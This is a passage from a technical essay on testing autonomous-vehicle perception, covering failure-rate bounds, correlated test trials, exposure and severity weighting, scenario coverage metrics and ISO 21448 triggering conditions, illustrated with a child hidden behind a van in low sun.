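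The same arithmetic makes it impractical to prove a low rate of fatal crashes by driving. Human-driven cars have about one death per 100 million miles. *Certified Control* (2021) estimates that showing a lower rate for autonomous cars with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles of driving. Any change to the code invalidates that evidence.

The bound applies only if the trials are independent and come from the conditions of interest. A test family of 300 cases meets neither requirement. The tester chose the cases to cover combinations of conditions, so a quarter may take place on an unlit road even if few real encounters do. The cases are also not independent, because they share a child, a street and a renderer. Suppose a detector consistently misses 2% of children, perhaps because of their clothes or build. If all 300 cases use the same randomly chosen child, there is a 98% chance that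 none of them will reveal the problem. With 300 different randomly chosen children, the chance is about 0.2%.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show that whether a test is conclusive can depend on what counts as one trial. They studied lidar detectors that discard uncertain detections of cars. They set the cut-off in one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether it kept the share of wrong detections below a limit in another, such as rain. When they counted every frame as an independent trial, 168 of 240 outcomes were conclusive. But frames from one recording show the same cars, road and weather. When they counted each recording as one trial, only five outcomes were conclusive. Their 968 rainy frames came from 24 recordings. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3% for 968 independent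 trials and 12% for 24.

Even a slight doubt that test runs are independent can weaken the claim they support. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) calculated the strongest claim a cautious assessor could make after 100,000 runs without a failure, for software that cannot be fault-free. With 99% confidence, an assessor certain that the runs were independent could claim a failure rate below about one in 21,000, but one who started with a 0.35% suspicion that they were positively correlated could claim only a rate below one in ten. The latter figure is a worst-case bound, not an estimate of the true rate.

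Salako and Zhao list reasons why a system that can fail might still pass a long series of tests. The inputs may all have been easy by chance, the generator may be unable to produce the inputs that cause failures, or the check may miss failures. All three can affect a test family. They also find that a few failures can eventually support a stronger claim than none, because they rule out the possibility that every run was bound to end the same way.

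To use the 3/n bound, a tester would have to draw encounters at random from real traffic, each with its own child, street and time of day. The bound would then apply to encounters of that kind. A test family can still contribute to such an argument. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), simulation provides an initial level of confidence, which road-test results then raise or lower.

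### Weighting by exposure and harm

A test set usually contains far more darkness than ordinary traffic does, because the tester wants to find failures there. The overall failure rate therefore depends on the mix of cases. These are invented rates for two detectors:

| | Failure rate by day | Failure rate at night | Overall, half of the cases at night | Overall, one encounter in five at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
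| Detector A | 0.1% | 2.0% | 1.05% | 0.48% |
| Detector B | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.90% | 0.72% |

Detector B looks better in the test set, but detector A would fail less often on the road. The last column shows the sum of each detector's failure rates, each multiplied by how often the condition occurs. For A, this is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%.

A tester may not know how often the car will meet children at night. Patel and Jung point out that a detector that stays within a limit in every condition also stays within it under any mix of those conditions, provided the recordings of each condition resemble that condition in real operation. Both detectors exceed a 1% limit at night, so the tester can tell that neither qualifies without knowing the mix.

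Low sun and children stepping into the road may be related, so multiplying their separate frequencies can misstate how often they occur together. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to account for this possibility. In winter, for example, many children walk to school soon after sunrise. If low sun accounts for 5% of driving time but 20% of encounters with children, multiplying the separate frequencies underestimates the combination by a factor of four.

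The failures also differ in severity. A slightly late detection by day may lead to a collision at walking pace, while a car that never detects the child at night hits the child at full speed. Suppose 2% of detector A's daytime failures and 30% of its night-time failures cause a serious injury. Out of 100,000 encounters, the 80,000 by day lead to 80 failures and about two serious injuries, and the 20,000 at night lead to 400 failures and 120 serious injuries. Night accounts for a fifth of the encounters, 83% of the failures and 99% of the serious injuries.

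Average errors can also hide such differences. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines how sensor noise affects driving models that combine images and language. Two kinds of disturbance can shift the planned path by the same average amount even when one causes mostly minor deviations and the other causes more severe ones. The study therefore limits the share of severe outcomes separately. For the van example, a tester could report the number of failures and the impact speed in each.

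### Measuring coverage over parameters

A coverage figure is a fraction, and its value depends on what the tester counts. The 12 cases in the covering array for the van example score very differently on four measures:

| What the tester counts | Covered | Possible | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values, such as dawn | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| Pairs, such as dawn with a van | 89 | 89 | 100% |
| Combinations of three values | 119 | 261 | 46% |
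| Complete cases | 12 | 216 | 6% |

For continuous parameters, the tester has to divide the range into bins. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports 100% coverage of the approach angle because its tests reached all eight bins. If eight equal bins covered a full circle, a single test anywhere in a bin would count as covering all 45° of it. The study also weights combinations by their importance to safety, which makes the index more relevant but requires the tester to make another choice.

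Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) write in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* that engineers usually measure coverage for one factor at a time, or for combinations of two or three. They propose representing each traffic scene as a network of road users and the relations between them, so that scenes with different numbers of road users can be compared. These relations describe whether one road user is ahead of, beside or opposite another, so a tester would have to add light and occlusion.

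### Measuring coverage over recorded drives

For recorded driving, the tester has to work out afterwards which scenarios occurred. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) defines each feature of a scenario by a logical formula. For example, a pedestrian counts as crossing if they are at any moment in the car's lane and no more than 10 m ahead. Three features that can each be present or absent give eight possible classes, and a single recording covers one of them. Arranging the features in a tree excludes some impossible combinations, such as a lane change on a single-lane road.

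The team simulated 100 drives of five minutes in CARLA and treated each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle. This produced 113,767 segments, which a computer classified in about two hours. The coverage depended heavily on how many features the team combined:

| Features included | Share of possible classes observed |
|---|---|
| Road layout and driving manoeuvres | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
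| Pedestrians crossing in different surroundings | More than 90% |
| Road layout together with other road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

With all features included, 3,702 classes never occurred. More driving of the same kind would fill these gaps slowly, because common situations dominate. In the 48% row, 15 of the 175 observed classes accounted for three quarters of the segments. Some gaps had simple causes. For instance, heavy traffic never occurred at a yield sign because the three maps had only one junction with a yield sign, on a small side road. A tester can use a list of the missing classes to decide which scenarios to generate.

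The figure for pedestrians provides little information about the van example, because the formula does not account for whether an obstacle hid the pedestrian beforehand. The figure also does not measure whether a car would detect anyone, because the simulator supplied every position exactly. Schallau and colleagues acknowledge that real sensor data would contain errors.

Using broader categories is an easy way to raise a coverage figure. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) applied ten scenario categories to drone recordings of German motorways, and at least one category applied in about 75% of all moments. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise this to 100% without any new recordings. Another of their measures is based on how often each category occurs with each feature, such as a truck nearby. It was 100% when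 they required ten examples of every combination, but lower when they required more.

They also distinguish coverage from completeness, meaning that nothing is missing from the data. The distinction matters for logs made by a car's own sensors. If the car never detected a child behind a van, the log contains no child, and the segment counts as an uneventful drive past a parked van. Coverage can therefore be high even though the log omits the encounters a perception test is meant to find.

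### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

Coverage has an official role in ISO 21448, the safety standard for equipment that works as built but is still insufficient. Its central term is the triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions* (2024) sets out the chain of causes. In the van example, low sun is the triggering condition, and it exposes the camera's inability to record both a bright sky and a dark figure. The child is then missing from the world model, so the car does not brake, which is dangerous because the child is in its path.

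A triggering condition is often a combination of factors. For a missed object, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) includes the object itself in the condition, along with the weather or unusual appearance that makes it hard to detect. For example, low sun may be harmless when a child wears pale clothes.

Testers can find out whether a suspected condition is a triggering condition by comparing results with and without it. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes this comparison and uses it to find the level at which the condition begins to matter. Testers make the same comparison when they run a test family that changes only the light.

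ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Manufacturers have to evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios directly and show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. A test family mainly helps with the known scenarios, but it can also uncover new ones. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) flags a generated layout as unknown and hazardous when it makes the navigation software break a safety limit. Once engineers have seen the failure, they know about the scenario and can try to fix the cause. This reduces the number of unknown hazardous scenarios by one, but it doesn't show how many are left.

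The standard does not set a sufficient number of cases. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating the remaining risk. Generated scenarios have to represent the whole operational design domain and foreseeable misuse, and they have to help reduce the number of hazardous scenarios. Coverage therefore supports an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable but cannot replace that argument. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), which builds scenario families by combining one driving behaviour with many conditions, calls its coverage measure a possible input to such an argument. Patel and Jung add that the standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment, so a result from clear weather needs a separate test before anyone applies it to rain.

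### What a fixed set of cases is good for

A fixed test family is most useful for comparing versions of the same software. If a new version fails three of the 216 van cases that the old version passed, developers know which combinations got worse. A simulator can repeat all 216 cases after every update, though the tester should rerun any case whose result changed, since the change may be due to chance.

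Structured cases also reveal interactions between light and occlusion that separate tests would miss, and they let an auditor see gaps in the testing. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* links every scenario to the malfunctions it tests. With such a record, a regulator who asks how a manufacturer tested detection of children in low sun can see the requirement, the cases and the results. Structured cases have these advantages even if they are not representative of traffic.

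### Objections to relying on coverage

Critics can object that a generator varies only the factors on its list. The van family includes no dirty windscreen, no child under an umbrella and no reflection from a shop window. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* makes a similar point about grouping recorded scenarios by chosen features, since the groups can represent only what those features describe. De Gelder and colleagues also warn that the conditions a car meets may differ from those it was designed for.

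Field monitoring is the best way to find factors that the generator omits. When a car detects a child at 8 m, software can search the stored images for the first one in which the child was visible. The time between that image and the detection is the detection delay, and an unusually long delay may reveal a factor that the generator should include. After the Tempe crash, for example, a tester would add a person pushing a bicycle. But monitoring finds such factors only after the car has exposed the public to them, and it may miss a child whom the car passes without ever detecting. Lidar can reveal some of what the camera misses, but not what both sensors miss.

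A tester can also set the limits of the ranges where the car performs well. A range that starts with the sun at 10° leaves out the worst of the glare, yet the tester can still claim full coverage. Someone other than the developer can check the limits against the operational design domain. Within those limits, adaptive search can find failures that the chosen values missed, as it did for Tuncali and colleagues. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Each case depends on the results of earlier ones, so 300 cases without a failure do not give the 1% bound. The search may also miss a failure confined to a narrow range of conditions far from where it began.

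The third objection is that developers who see the test cases will tune the software to them. They may do this without intending to cheat, by retraining after each failure until every case passes. A perfect score then partly reflects the retraining. An independent tester can guard against this by keeping some cases hidden from the developers. These should include new children, vans and streets, because changing only the sun angle on a familiar child tests very little. Whenever the developers learn from a failure on a hidden case, that case becomes part of the development set and the tester needs a new one.

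Held-out cases from the same generator still use the same renderer and leave out the same things. Developers might unintentionally train a detector to recognise the way this simulator draws people, and the detector would then pass the new cases for the wrong reason. Because of the reality gap, the tester also needs some physical runs with unfamiliar dummies, but can do far fewer of these than simulated runs.
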